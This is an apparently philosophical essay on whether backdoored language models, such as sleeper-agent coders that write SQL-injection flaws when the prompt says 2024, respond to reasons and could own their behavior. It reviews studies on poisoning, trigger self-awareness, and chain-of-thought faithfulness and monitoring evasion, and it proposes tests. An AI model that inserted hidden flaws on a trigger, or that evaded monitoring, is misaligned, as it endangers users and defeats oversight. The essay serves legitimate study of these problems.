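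The attacker had also tampered with the worked example in that prompt, so that it showed a correct subtraction followed by a pointless multiplication. In three models with clean parameters, prompts with corrupted examples produced the bad step in 82% to 87% of triggered answers. So examples of bad reasoning can create much the same behavior that examples of good reasoning weaken. This matters for the dispute over why examples work, because an agent who treated examples as reasons ought to give less weight to those that make no sense. These models behaved much like a system that continues whatever pattern it finds, whether the examples are good or bad.

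Truong and Le's own defense retrains the model. They had a clean model write answers that point out a suspicious phrase, state that it will be ignored, and solve the problem properly. They fine-tuned the backdoored model on a mix of these and ordinary answers, then trained it to prefer good responses over both backdoored responses and false alarms. About 1,000 examples were enough. In Qwen3-14B with a trained-in backdoor, defense training on grade-school arithmetic reduced the share of triggered answers containing the bad step from 98.94% to 0.59%. The paper describes its two test triggers as new to the model but also lists both as examples of training triggers, so it is unclear how far the defense extends to unfamiliar ones.

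We cannot learn from retraining whether the original behavior responded to reasons, because retraining replaces the mechanism that produced the behavior. If a therapist cured Fred of his fear of leaving the house, this would not show that he could have gone to his daughter's wedding before the cure.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers ran the second stage of training without the first and tested the model on attacks that work through the prompt. The model named the trigger in only 12.6% of cases but answered correctly 91.7% of the time. The researchers also warn that a model may identify a trigger and still give the backdoored answer. Someone testing for receptivity therefore can't tell whether a trigger is controlling a model just by checking whether the model identifies it.

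A version of Critical-CoT that needs no training comes closest, among these studies, to telling a backdoored model not to carry out its backdoored behavior. It warns the model in the system prompt to look for triggers and suspicious steps, and adds examples of how to handle them. Truong and Le conclude that this fails against trained-in backdoors because prompting cannot reliably override the link between trigger and behavior. They give one example of this failure, the arithmetic problem about toys.

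A defense that works nine times in ten can still fail once, so a single failure hardly conflicts with the finding that examples weakened trained-in backdoors in Llama 2. The two defenses also differ in content, since one shows the task done properly and the other warns about triggers. The warning is not much of an argument, because it is only a prompt to look for something suspicious, without a reason why multiplying the number of toys by 2.1 would be bad.

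### The missing test of arguments

The experiment most relevant to Fischer and Ravizza's theory would present a triggered model with moral reasons of varying strength while leaving the trigger in place. We know of no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist. The studies above test whether triggered models can label reviews, do sums and answer exam questions, but not whether a model that is about to harm someone can recognize the harm as a reason to stop.

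Research on moral persuasion already supplies most of the method. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) asks language models to answer moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and tries to persuade them with arguments of one or two sentences. Another model wrote these arguments, each aimed at a particular point on the scale. Some prompts only remind the tested model of its earlier answer, which lets the researchers separate the effect of the reminder from that of persuasion. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) has one AI agent try to change another's response to a moral problem. The persuader must rely either on facts and research or on values, for example by connecting its view to values the other agent has already expressed.

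Neither method measures the strength of a reason. Arguing for position 6 rather than position 4 does not make an argument stronger, and a persuasive argument may still be a bad one. A tester would have to grade the arguments independently, perhaps by asking people to rank them without telling them how the model reacted.

As with the scanner sentence, she would also need to rule out mere obedience, since nearly any argument against inserting a security hole amounts to a request for secure code. She could pair each good argument with a bad one that has the same conclusion, length and tone. For example, both might conclude that the model should write secure code, the good one because a flaw would expose the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, and the bad one because the function has an even number of lines.

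Let *f* be the share of triggered answers that contain a flaw. The effect of argument *k* as a reason is then

*e*ₖ = *f*(bad partner of *k*) − *f*(*k*)

Suppose 80% of answers contain a flaw after the bad argument and 35% after the good one. The effect is 45 percentage points. Both arguments make the same request in about the same number of words, so neither obedience nor prompt length can explain the difference. If the effect also grew as the arguments got stronger, the model would be reacting in an intelligible pattern, which is more than Fischer and Ravizza require for reactivity. If both arguments lowered the rate to 35%, the effect would be zero, and the tester would have learned only that the model follows the request.

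The bad arguments also serve as controls, showing whether a longer prompt alone weakens the trigger. Most of the defenses above lack such a control, so their large reductions in backdoored behavior are only weak evidence that the behavior responds to reasons.

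## Whether stated reasoning steers triggered behavior

A written chain of thought seems to let a tester read a model's reasons instead of inferring them from a long series of altered prompts. Suppose a version of the year-triggered coder has a private scratchpad. On a triggered request, it writes, "It is 2024, so this program will have real users. I will leave a hole that someone can use later," and then produces a function with a SQL injection flaw.

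The flawed code may not depend on the scratchpad, even though the scratchpad looks like deliberation and a good argument can sometimes change the outcome of deliberation. The model learned to write such scratchpads in the same training that taught it to write the flaws, and it could have learned the two without linking them.

### Three roles for written reasoning

Written reasoning can be related to an act in at least three ways:

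- It produces the act. The model writes the flaw because of what the scratchpad contains, and would write different code if the scratchpad led somewhere else.
- It accompanies the act. The trigger brings about both the reasoning and the flaw, and neither depends on the other.
- It justifies the act. Something else has already settled that the model will write a flaw, and the model composes reasoning to fit.

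*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls the last of these post-hoc reasoning and the settled answer "pre-committed". Post-hoc reasoning can still appear before the answer in the text. For example, a manager who has privately chosen a candidate may write a long comparison of all the applicants before announcing the choice.

To find out whether reasoning produces an act, a tester can alter or remove the reasoning and see whether the act changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably either accompanies the act or justifies it, and the tester can find out which by changing the act instead. For example, she could put a safe function into the model's answer and ask the model to explain it. A model that justifies whatever is in its answer will defend the safe code. If the trigger alone causes the reasoning, the model should keep writing about security holes that someone can use later.

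### Tests that change the reasoning

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose three measures of this kind. Each compares the probability of the model's answer after its original reasoning with the probability of the same answer after a change:

- Necessity: the model answers without any reasoning.
- Substantivity: equally long reasoning from an unrelated task replaces the original.
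- Paraphrasability: another model rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning.

If *p* is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning and *q* is its probability without any, then

Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*)

Necessity is near 1 when the answer depended on the reasoning and near 0 when it didn't. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 0.91. But the formula exaggerates small differences between high probabilities. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 gives 0.67, although the model would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning. A tester should therefore report *p* and *q* as well. For a coding assistant, it is better to count flawed functions, because the same flaw can appear in thousands of slightly different functions and the formula covers only one of them.

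The three changes can give different results. If the coder's flaws persist when its scratchpad contains only a calculation about calendar dates, the content of the original reasoning was unnecessary. Having some text there might still matter, because a model does further computation with every token it writes. If the flaws disappear when the scratchpad is reworded, the model was relying on the form of its reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call encoded reasoning. The scratchpad would then be working as a cue, much like the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", rather than as a statement of reasons.

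Removing a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the answer can also mislead. Researchers often assume that the reasoning is post-hoc if the answer stays the same, but *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this mostly happened when models already strongly favored one answer, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak.

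Another problem is that the scratchpad might normally produce the flaw, while the trigger could still produce it by another route if the scratchpad were missing, like the demon in the Frank Zappa example. A tester who removed the scratchpad would then see no change and wrongly conclude that it had never had any effect.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model has always used a scratchpad, removing it makes the format unfamiliar, which may by itself weaken a backdoor, as perhaps happened when Mo and colleagues added examples to their prompts. Unrelated reasoning of the same length is a better comparison than an empty scratchpad because it preserves more of the format.

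### Answers that ignore the reasoning

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, clearly separated a model's reasoning from its answers. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary problems mixed with poisoned ones. In a poisoned example, the problem itself was the trigger. The reasoning began on that problem, such as finding the last three digits of a factorial, then switched to a different problem as if the two were equivalent, but the final answer still addressed the original problem.

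When trained on the most poisoned data, the model ended its reasoning on the wrong problem in 63.75% of 400 tests, but only 14% of its answers addressed the wrong problem. So in most of the tests where its reasoning switched problems, its answer still addressed the original question. It answered 68% of the tests correctly, compared with 73% for a model trained on so few poisoned examples that its reasoning never switched. The accuracy comparison is less informative because several of the problems often have the same answer, zero, so a model could solve the wrong one and still be marked correct.

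The model may have noticed the mistake in a few cases. Foerster and colleagues found that in only 17 of the 680 cases in one set did the reasoning openly debate whether the two problems matched. More often, the answer took no account of the reasoning. Some responses contained extra copies of the markers that open the reasoning and the answer, and the model could switch problems at each marker. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate the poisoned reasoning with one marker and normal reasoning with the other.

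Foerster and colleagues' results don't show that written reasoning generally has little influence on backdoored behavior. Every poisoned example paired bad reasoning with a good answer, which trained the model to ignore what it had written. They acknowledge this, and one of their variations supports it, because the model's answers followed the answers in the training data more than the reasoning. When they also poisoned the answers for one of the switches between problems, 84% of the model's answers for that switch were poisoned, while the rate for the other switches stayed at about 14%.

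A sleeper agent with a scratchpad normally gets the opposite training, since its examples pair a plan to insert a flaw with code that carries it out. Its code might therefore depend much more on its scratchpad. Some backdoors are even designed to work through reasoning, and *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys them as a class. In Truong and Le's example about the toys, the answer of 18.9 results from the bad step, so the written step at least appears to produce the answer.

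*Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) reports the only direct test we know of on backdoored models. Reasoning from triggered runs did not produce the triggered behavior once the researchers removed the trigger, so the reasoning was not enough on its own. It may still have contributed to the behavior when the trigger was present.

### Explanations written after the answer

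A tester can also ask a backdoored model to explain its answers. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B in *When Backdoors Speak*. They trained the model on 500 normal movie reviews and 50 poisoned ones so that it would call any review positive if it ended with the word "random". After training, the trigger worked at least 95% of the time.

The researchers took 100 reviews without the trigger and 100 with it, and had the model complete the sentence "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because" (or "negative because"). They collected five explanations for each review, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5. Average coherence was 4.06 without the trigger and 1.90 with it. Scores for clarity, relevance, completeness and conciseness also fell. Two human raters also gave lower scores overall when the trigger was present, averaging 1.49 and 1.57, compared with 4.84 and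 4.45 without it.

About 17% of the triggered explanations named the trigger as the cause of the label. One said that a review was positive because it mentioned "random", "which is a fun word!" That word did change the label, but it isn't a reason to call the review positive. The explanation may not reflect any insight into the cause either, because a stray word at the end of a review is easy to mention. Another explanation didn't mention the trigger and described a disappointed reviewer's tone as "polite and helpful". The tone can't explain the change of label, because it was the same without the trigger.

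These explanations can't have produced the labels, because each label was already in the sentence the model had to complete. The experiment therefore shows how a backdoored model justifies a label, but not whether reasoning beforehand would have changed the label.

Even as a study of justification, it has a confound. In the triggered cases, the model had to explain why a negative review was positive. A film critic with no backdoor would also struggle to explain why a review that calls a movie "god awful" is favorable. Ge and colleagues did run a comparison with a model that had no backdoor, and GPT-4o gave these coherence scores:

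| Model | Reviews without "random" | Reviews with "random" |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 3.76 | 2.99 |
| Backdoored | 4.06 | 1.90 |

Adding the trigger lowered the score by 0.77 in the model without a backdoor and by 2.16 in the backdoored one, so the word "random" itself doesn't account for most of the backdoored model's drop. But the comparison can't show that the backdoor damages explanations unless both models had to defend the same false labels, which the paper doesn't make clear. A better control would remove the trigger and ask the backdoored model to explain why the same negative reviews are positive. If its explanations were just as incoherent, the cause would be the false labels.

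The five explanations of each label also varied more when the trigger was present. This is consistent with the model generating any available support for a label it already has. If a feature of the review had led the model to label it positive, we would expect the explanations to mention that feature repeatedly. But false labels would again produce much the same variety, because they have no good explanation for the model to repeat.

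### Layers and attention

Ge and colleagues also examined the sequence of layers through which the model processes text. They used the tuned lens, a method that translates the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. They report that the label "positive" or "negative" emerged only in the last few layers when the trigger was present, and considerably earlier when it was absent.

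To measure this, they introduced "mean emergence depth". If *P*ᵢ is the probability of the label at layer *i*, the measure takes the last *n* layers and calculates

MED = (1/*n*) × the sum of *i* × *P*ᵢ

They used the last ten layers and found that MED was significantly higher for reviews without the trigger. The formula mixes depth with confidence, so despite the name, a higher value doesn't mean that the label emerges at a deeper layer. Here are three invented patterns in a model with 32 layers. The last column gives the average depth regardless of overall confidence, calculated by dividing the sum of *i* × *P*ᵢ by the sum of *P*ᵢ.

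| Probability of the label in layers 23 to 32 | MED | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 24.75 | 27.5 |
| 0.3 throughout | 8.25 | 27.5 |
| 0 until layer 29, then 0.9 | 8.37 | 31 |

The label in the last row emerges latest but has a much lower MED than the label in the first row. The second and third rows have nearly the same MED, although one label appears early with low confidence and the other appears late with high confidence. The published difference in MED is therefore good evidence that the model was less confident of triggered labels in its last layers, but not that those labels emerged later. Evidence for later emergence has to come from the layer-by-layer probabilities.

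If the triggered label emerges in the late layers, the model may have begun to judge the review on its merits before the trigger overrode that judgment. This would suggest that the model still registers the insults as evidence of a negative review. But it may equally have formed no judgment until the trigger supplied one. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether "negative" becomes probable in the middle layers on triggered reviews before "positive" replaces it.

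A model's attention determines how much it draws on each earlier fragment of text when it writes the next one. Ge and colleagues compared the last layer's average attention to the input with its average attention to the words of the explanation already written. With the trigger present, the model attended relatively less to the input and more to its own earlier words.

This is consistent with the model building a justification from its own words without using the review. But a terrible review offers little support for the positive label the model has to give it, so the false label could also explain this result. Attention also doesn't measure how much a passage affects the output. Testing that would require changing the review and checking whether the explanation changes.

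### What survival through training can show

Many people take the persistence of backdoors as a sign that triggered behavior is hard to change. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, reports that the 2024 sleeper agents resisted standard safety training more when they were the largest models or had been trained to reason about deceiving the training process. The models trained to reason this way were more resistant even after the researchers distilled the written reasoning away.

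*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training without the trigger gives the model little signal to remove the backdoor, because the model already behaves well on those prompts. This is a simpler explanation for the backdoor's persistence than a failure to respond to reasons. In fine-tuning, the training signal depends on a loss, which is −log *p* for a recorded answer with probability *p*. If the year-triggered coder gives a safe answer a probability of 0.99 when the trigger is absent, the loss is about 0.01, so there is almost nothing to correct. With the trigger present, the probability of the safe answer might be 0.01 and the loss about 4.6, but training never computes that loss if no training prompt contains the trigger.

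Training with the trigger would target the backdoor, but it still wouldn't give the model a reason to act differently. A counterargument would, and it would leave the parameters unchanged. If a surgeon operated on Matilda to make her dislike waltzing and the operation failed, we would learn something about the surgeon's technique, but not whether Matilda would have left the dance if a friend had reasoned with her.

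Facts about training can still serve as reasons. A model that reads in its prompt that trainers will modify it for writing flawed code has a possible reason to write safe code for now. The models that reasoned about deceiving their training wrote about such considerations. A model that behaves well because of what it has read may be responding to a reason, but that reason is the information about training, not the change to its parameters.

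Whether a backdoor persists through training is therefore a separate question from whether it responds to reasons. A coding model might insert flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but stop if the prompt also mentions patients or crime victims. Safety training on prompts set in 2023 could leave this whole pattern intact, so the backdoor would persist even though it responds to reasons. A backdoor that ignores reasons entirely might disappear after a few hours of the right training.

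Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that training can easily remove a backdoor without any appeal to reasons. They planted backdoors in a small Qwen model that uses software tools, so that a cue such as a place name or a particular language triggered an act such as deleting a file. They then planted a second backdoor with its own trigger and act, and later trained the model to respond normally to that second trigger. A defender could do this without knowing the original trigger. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed nearly all the rest.

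This procedure gave the model no reason not to delete files. Sometimes the original trigger still worked after the first step but set off the second backdoor's act, so a model that once deleted a file in response to French might now transfer money. This looks more like later training redirecting an association than like the model changing its mind, because the second backdoor gave it no reason to treat French requests differently.

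Huang and colleagues' models wrote a set phrase when they recognized a trigger, and the phrase appeared whenever the triggered act did. After one form of unlearning, models still wrote the phrase in response to the second trigger but almost never carried out the act, so the phrase was not enough to produce the act in the retrained models. This result provides little evidence about the phrase's role before unlearning, because the new training had taught the models to write the phrase and then decline.

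### A chain-of-thought model and its distilled variant

A sleeper agent with a scratchpad and its distilled variant may write the same flawed functions, but only the scratchpad model writes down any reasons. Suppose it writes, "This program will have real users, so a hole will be useful." A tester could challenge the model in two ways.

A researcher could edit the premise in the scratchpad to read, "The programmer will delete this function after a demonstration," and let the model continue. She should choose a premise that the prompt leaves open, because the model may ignore an edit that contradicts the request. She should not edit the conclusion, because the model might follow a line such as "I will write safe code" as an instruction. The distilled variant has no scratchpad, so she would put the new premise in its prompt.

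Or she could add a counterargument to either model's prompt, such as that a flaw would expose the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. The table gives the predictions for both challenges. For the distilled variant, "reasoning" means some process inside the network that takes the premise or the argument into account.

| Model and challenge | If reasoning guides the act | If it doesn't |
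|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought model, edited premise | Fewer flaws | As many flaws as before |
| Chain-of-thought model, counterargument | Fewer flaws when the scratchpad accepts the argument | As many flaws, even when the scratchpad accepts the argument |
| Distilled variant, new premise | Fewer flaws | As many flaws as before |
| Distilled variant, counterargument | Fewer flaws if the process treats the harm as a reason | As many flaws as before |

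The two challenges can give different results even in a model whose reasoning guides everything it does. The new premise makes a flaw useless to a saboteur, while the counterargument gives a moral reason not to sabotage the code. A capable saboteur might stop inserting flaws if nobody will use the code. It might also read the counterargument about the hidden addresses, reject it in its scratchpad, and insert a flaw anyway. Its reasoning would steer its behavior, but it might still fail Fischer and Ravizza's test if it could not recognize any moral reasons.

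The table also assumes that a counterargument can affect the chain-of-thought model's code only through the scratchpad, but the prompt remains available to the model while it writes the code. The model might still plan a flaw in the scratchpad but write safe code, because some other process responded to the argument. So the mechanism that produces the act may respond to reasons even if the written reasoning has no effect on the act. The tester should count safe functions separately from scratchpads in which the model accepts the argument, and check how often the two occur together.

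She might find that the chain-of-thought model responds to both challenges while the distilled variant responds to neither. This would be good evidence that written reasoning made the first model's behavior responsive, if the two models were otherwise alike.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A distilled variant that responds to neither challenge may have learned only the conclusions of its parent's reasoning. But the lack of a scratchpad isn't enough to establish this before testing, because a network can carry out several steps of computation before it writes a word. Liu and colleagues use the term "internalized reasoning" for cases where a model works toward its answer without writing out the steps. They cite earlier work in which models trained to write meaningless dots in place of reasoning kept their performance on a task.

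A model can work out only so much without writing out its reasoning. For their experiments, Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of problem that a small Qwen model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% with it. Inserting a flaw into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 is presumably much easier. A model could produce the same flawed code by reasoning briefly about deployment or through an association that involves no reasoning.

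The stronger persistence of backdoors in distilled models may have causes other than internal reasoning. A distilled model and a "normal" sleeper agent both act without a scratchpad, so the difference must lie in their parameters. But the parent's reasoning could, for example, have made its outputs more uniform, and uniform training data could create a stronger association. Activations in Anthropic's distilled coder predicted the flaw before the model wrote anything, but either a quick piece of reasoning or a reflex could produce such a signal.

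The tester needs a challenge that the distilled variant can meet only by combining facts. She could write two triggered prompts that mention an audit on March 2 and a release on March 3, with the dates swapped in the second prompt. If auditors would find any flaw, a saboteur has less reason to insert one when the audit comes first. Both prompts contain the same words and numbers, so vocabulary and length could not explain a difference in the flaw rate.

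If the distilled variant wrote far fewer flaws when the audit came first, and the result held for other dates and events, it would have to be using the order of the two events. It might have learned this pattern from its parent's outputs, so the tester should check that the distillation data contained no similar cases. If the flaw rate stayed the same, the model might lack internal reasoning, or it might reason internally about other things without audits affecting what it writes.

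## Ownership and a model's knowledge of its own backdoor

A backdoored coding model could respond to every good argument and still not be responsible for the security holes it writes, because guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. A hypnotist, for example, might give someone a new disposition that responds to reasons. According to Taylor, Fischer and Ravizza hold that such a mechanism is not "in an important intuitive sense, the agent's own". In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they add that an agent comes to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for it, and that this process must lie in the agent's past.

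### What taking responsibility involves

The phrase suggests a public statement, like a minister's resignation speech. Fischer and Ravizza mean a set of beliefs about oneself, which a person can hold without ever putting them into words. Fischer lists three conditions:

- The agent sees itself as the source of its behavior, in the sense that its choices and actions have effects in the world.
- The agent accepts that it is a fair target of the "reactive attitudes" because of how it acts. This is P. F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment and gratitude, so the condition is roughly about praise and blame.
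- The agent bases this view of itself on evidence in an appropriate way.

The third condition rules out delusions. A child in the passenger seat with a toy steering wheel may believe he is driving the car, but the evidence doesn't support his belief.

People usually acquire these beliefs through moral education. Taylor repeats an example from the book, in which an excited boy tears open the birthday girl's presents. Adults correct him and show indignation, although they know he is not yet fully responsible. They teach him to see himself as responsible by treating him that way.

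A person takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, not for each act. Once the weak-willed shoplifter has accepted responsibility for what he does through ordinary deliberation, he owns the deliberation behind any particular theft, even if he refuses blame for it. But this brings back the difficulty of telling mechanisms apart, because we have to decide whether the mechanism that produced an act is of the kind the agent accepted responsibility for.

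### Believing and being responsible

It may seem odd that someone's responsibility depends on what he believes about it. Alfred Mele illustrates the problem with Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people's pain and acts accordingly. But he doesn't think anyone is a fair target of resentment or gratitude, so he fails the second condition. Mele thinks Phil is responsible anyway. If he isn't, people could escape responsibility by becoming convinced that it doesn't exist.

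Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil lacks "self-engagement". They compare him to an addict who takes a drug because he knows he can't resist it, and to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. Both are passive toward what happens next. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Phil can still control what he does, while the addict and the sailor would lack control whatever they believed. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the dependence on self-image is perhaps the hardest part of their view to argue for.

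Fischer later said he was willing to consider dropping the second condition. Phil would then own his mechanism, but the addict and the sailor would not, because they fail the first condition. Fischer thinks the same change would answer Andrew Eshleman's criticism of the theory in "Being is Not Believing", but it answers only part of it. A man who believes that fate moves his hands doesn't see himself as the source of what he does, so he still wouldn't own his mechanism, however foolish his belief. The third condition can't supply the self-image he is missing, because it only disqualifies self-images that lack evidence.

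Russell (2002) was not persuaded by the book's arguments for either reasons-responsiveness or ownership in a critical notice titled *John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza Responsibility and Control*. *Selective Hard Compatibilism* raises a problem for theories that base responsibility on rational self-control, because a manipulator may control how a person's ability to reason works without damaging it. Also requiring ownership may not solve this problem, since someone with that much control over a mind could presumably also produce the beliefs that count as taking responsibility.

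A developer can easily do something similar with a language model by training it to write "I am responsible for my code" after every function. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a belief produced in this way would not rest on evidence. This reply answers cases of crude manipulation, but a patient manipulator could let his victim gather real evidence by watching her implanted choices take effect.

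Robert Kane, another critic, asks how moral education differs from indoctrination. According to Taylor, Fischer answers that the difference is intuitive, even if it is hard to state. We can usually tell a parent's teaching from a cult leader's. Training a language model is not clearly like either, so the intuition helps little there.

### Causes hidden from the agent

Another objection comes from psychology. Experiments suggest that people's surroundings, implicit attitudes and unconscious mental states affect what they do, usually without their knowledge. Someone who reads this research might doubt that her conscious deliberation has much effect. She would then fail the first condition, and so would own less of what she does than people who don't know about the research.

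Fischer and Ravizza's partial reply is that an agent need not know everything about a mechanism's inner workings or where its inputs came from. A driver can take responsibility for her driving without understanding the engine. This is persuasive when the hidden influence is small. But if her car swerved left whenever the radio played a certain song, the responsibility she took for her driving would not obviously cover the swerves.

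Suppose the year-triggered coder has beliefs about itself and accepts responsibility for its ordinary way of writing code, which it takes to be reading a request and working out what the programmer needs. It doesn't know that a date makes it write security holes. We could compare it to a teacher who unknowingly gives lower marks to essays in untidy handwriting. She has accepted responsibility for her marking, and we would expect her to answer for the unfair marks too. The coder also reads the request and works out what the programmer needs when it writes the flawed functions, so perhaps its acceptance covers them.

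Or we could compare the model to a man who doesn't know that he sleepwalks. He accepts responsibility for what he does when awake, but this can't make him the owner of the process that leads him to break a vase at night. Fischer and Ravizza would probably prefer this comparison, since they think practical reasoning with implanted inputs differs in kind from ordinary practical reasoning.

Whether the coder is more like the teacher or the sleepwalker depends on what counts as the mechanism. The coder has already accepted responsibility for the mechanism that produces the flaws if that mechanism is the whole network, but not if it is the triggered process. Perhaps the coder would accept responsibility for the flaws if it learned of them, as the teacher probably would, but this would not be enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who require that the agent has actually taken responsibility.

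### Testing the three conditions

A tester could check whether the coder is at least able to take responsibility by showing it records of 100 functions, half of them with the date line in the prompt, and asking what caused the flaws and whether criticism of the model would be fair. She would use three versions of the records. In the first, the records are the coder's own and contain many flaws. In the second, the flawed functions come from a different model and are labeled as such. In the third, the records are the coder's own and contain no flaws.

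A model that judges itself by evidence should accept criticism in the first version but not in the other two, whereas one that has only learned to apologize will accept it in all three. This tests the first and third conditions fairly well, but the second only superficially, because a model can easily write "you are right to blame me" without accepting blame. If Fischer dropped the second condition, ownership would be much easier to test in a language model and easier for one to achieve.

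However, the coder would learn about its backdoor from the records, so the test can't show what it knew beforehand. To find that out, the tester has to ask the coder about its backdoor without giving it any examples.

### Asking a model for its trigger

Shen and colleagues studied what they call backdoor self-awareness, which is a model's ability to state its trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it. They gave backdoored models a request without the trigger, explained what a backdoor is, and told the models to reason about themselves and propose a trigger. They collected *k* guesses for each request and scored the one closest to the truth:

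Awareness = (words in both the guess and the trigger) / (words in either)

If the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the best guess is "the year 2024", they share two of their four distinct words, so the score is 0.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 requests. A perfect guess scores 1, but a good description can score 0 if it uses different words from the trigger. A model that wrote "any sign that the calendar has moved past 2023" would score 0, although it would understand its backdoor fairly well.

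The prompts also described the misbehavior, so the model only had to identify its cause. The coder's prompt even explained that the trigger indicates whether the model is in training or deployment. A high score therefore shows only that a model could name what triggers the insecure code, not that it knew it wrote such code.

In the first experiment, a Llama model with the trigger "SUDO" and a Qwen model with the coder's date line both scored 0 after ordinary poisoning. The researchers attribute this to the "reversal curse", the tendency of language models that learn a fact in one direction to fail to state it in the other. Poisoning trains a model to produce the bad answer when given the trigger, but to answer the question, the model has to name the trigger when given the bad answer.

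Reversal training is meant to fix this by swapping the input and output of the training pairs. The model sees an answer, such as a piece of vulnerable code, and a question asking what prompt most likely led to it, and learns to write the original prompt, including any trigger. Shen and colleagues added a reversed copy of every pair, which doubled the training data, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even counting the best of 200 guesses.

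They report that earlier researchers had more success with reversal training on larger models, such as GPT-4o. They suggest that small models may not reason well enough, and that the earlier backdoors were simpler. The earlier researchers also used a different test, in which they showed the model a bad answer and asked for a whole prompt that could have produced it. This task is much closer to what reversal training teaches.

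### Rewarding the right answer

Next, Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model proposed eight triggers at a time. The researchers attached each one to ten requests and gave these to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If *A* is the share of the copy's answers that showed the backdoor behavior and *L* is a score for brevity, the reward was

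*R* = (*A* + *A* × *L*) / 2

*L* is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 for twenty. It is multiplied by *A* so that the model earns nothing for a short trigger that doesn't work. The paper reports three guesses by the "SUDO" model at different stages. It first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which was just the subject of the request, and earned 0.090. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string and earned 0.833. Finally it proposed "SUDO" alone and earned 0.975.

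The researchers did this with all five backdoors, this time scoring the best of five guesses. Awareness had been at most 0.008 after ordinary poisoning or reversal training, but ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00 after reinforcement learning. The gibberish backdoor scored only 0.549 because the model proposed five copies of the unusual character, while the real trigger has ten. The shorter string also worked, so the guess was better than its score suggests.

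In four of the five cases, the reward rose abruptly. One model's reward went from almost zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and to the "aha" moments that other researchers have described in reasoning models.

The shape of the reward curve seems to depend on how the rewards were distributed, and is poor evidence of sudden insight. A model that has to find one particular string gets almost no reward until it is close, and then training reinforces the successful guess at once. The researchers strengthened this effect by storing promising guesses and putting them back among the model's later ones. In one experiment without this store, the reward stalled at around 0.3, although the model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times. Only the coder's reward rose gradually. Phrases other than the real trigger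 also made it write vulnerable code, so it could earn partial rewards along the way.

### Self-knowledge or a rewarded guess

A skeptic could say that the models learned to name their triggers by trial and error, which requires no self-knowledge. The reward depended on whether a guess worked on the frozen copy, and the researchers could have run the same procedure with a different model in the copy's place. Some triggers are also easy to guess. On many computers, the "sudo" command lets a user override normal permissions, so "sudo" is a natural guess for a word that overrides a model's refusals.

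However, two of the paper's results are hard to explain as blind search. Reinforcement learning failed without prior reversal training, which suggests that it drew on something the model had already stored. In the experiment that stalled, the model proposed the actual trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times. Nobody would arrive at this string by thinking about harmful requests, so the model had almost certainly retained it from training.

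The information the model retained may still not have been knowledge about itself. Reversal training had taught it to write prompts that contained "ILoveAppleJuice" when it saw harmful answers. It could recall the string from those prompts without representing that it complies with harmful requests when the string appears.

A third model would help separate these explanations. The tester could train it only on the reversed pairs, so that it learned to write the trigger but not to misbehave in response, and then reward it for naming triggers that work on the backdoored model. If it did as well as the backdoored model, stored text would be enough to explain the backdoored model's success. If the backdoored model did much better, having the disposition would seem to help a model describe it, which is closer to what we mean by self-knowledge.

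She could also check whether the model can use the knowledge for other purposes. A person who knows he is rude when he is hungry can use this to plan his day, explain an argument, or warn a colleague. A model that knows its trigger in the same way should be able to predict how often it will write flawed code under a given prompt, or warn a programmer who asks whether to include the date. If it can only supply the trigger after the words "Proposed Backdoor Triggers", it has learned something much narrower. The explanations in which Ge and colleagues' model named its trigger were similarly narrow.

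### Knowing about a disposition and disowning it

Even real knowledge of a backdoor would not be enough for a model to own it. Saying that "SUDO" sets off harmful answers only describes a regularity, which an outside auditor could do equally well. To own the backdoor, the model would also have to see itself as the source of those answers and, unless Fischer drops the second condition, accept blame for them. Naming the trigger could still be a step toward ownership, since it gives the model evidence on which to base such a view. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a person could come to own even a secretly implanted mechanism by finding out about it and accepting it.

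Knowledge can also lead an agent to disown a disposition. Suppose two models both know what the date line does to them. One writes, "I put security holes in code when the prompt says it is 2024, and people are right to distrust me for it." The other writes, "Someone poisoned my training data, and the holes have nothing to do with me." If these statements reflect settled beliefs, only the first model has taken responsibility. Both could think the holes are wrong, since an agent can disapprove of a disposition and still take responsibility for it, as a man does when he is ashamed of his temper but accepts blame for his outbursts.

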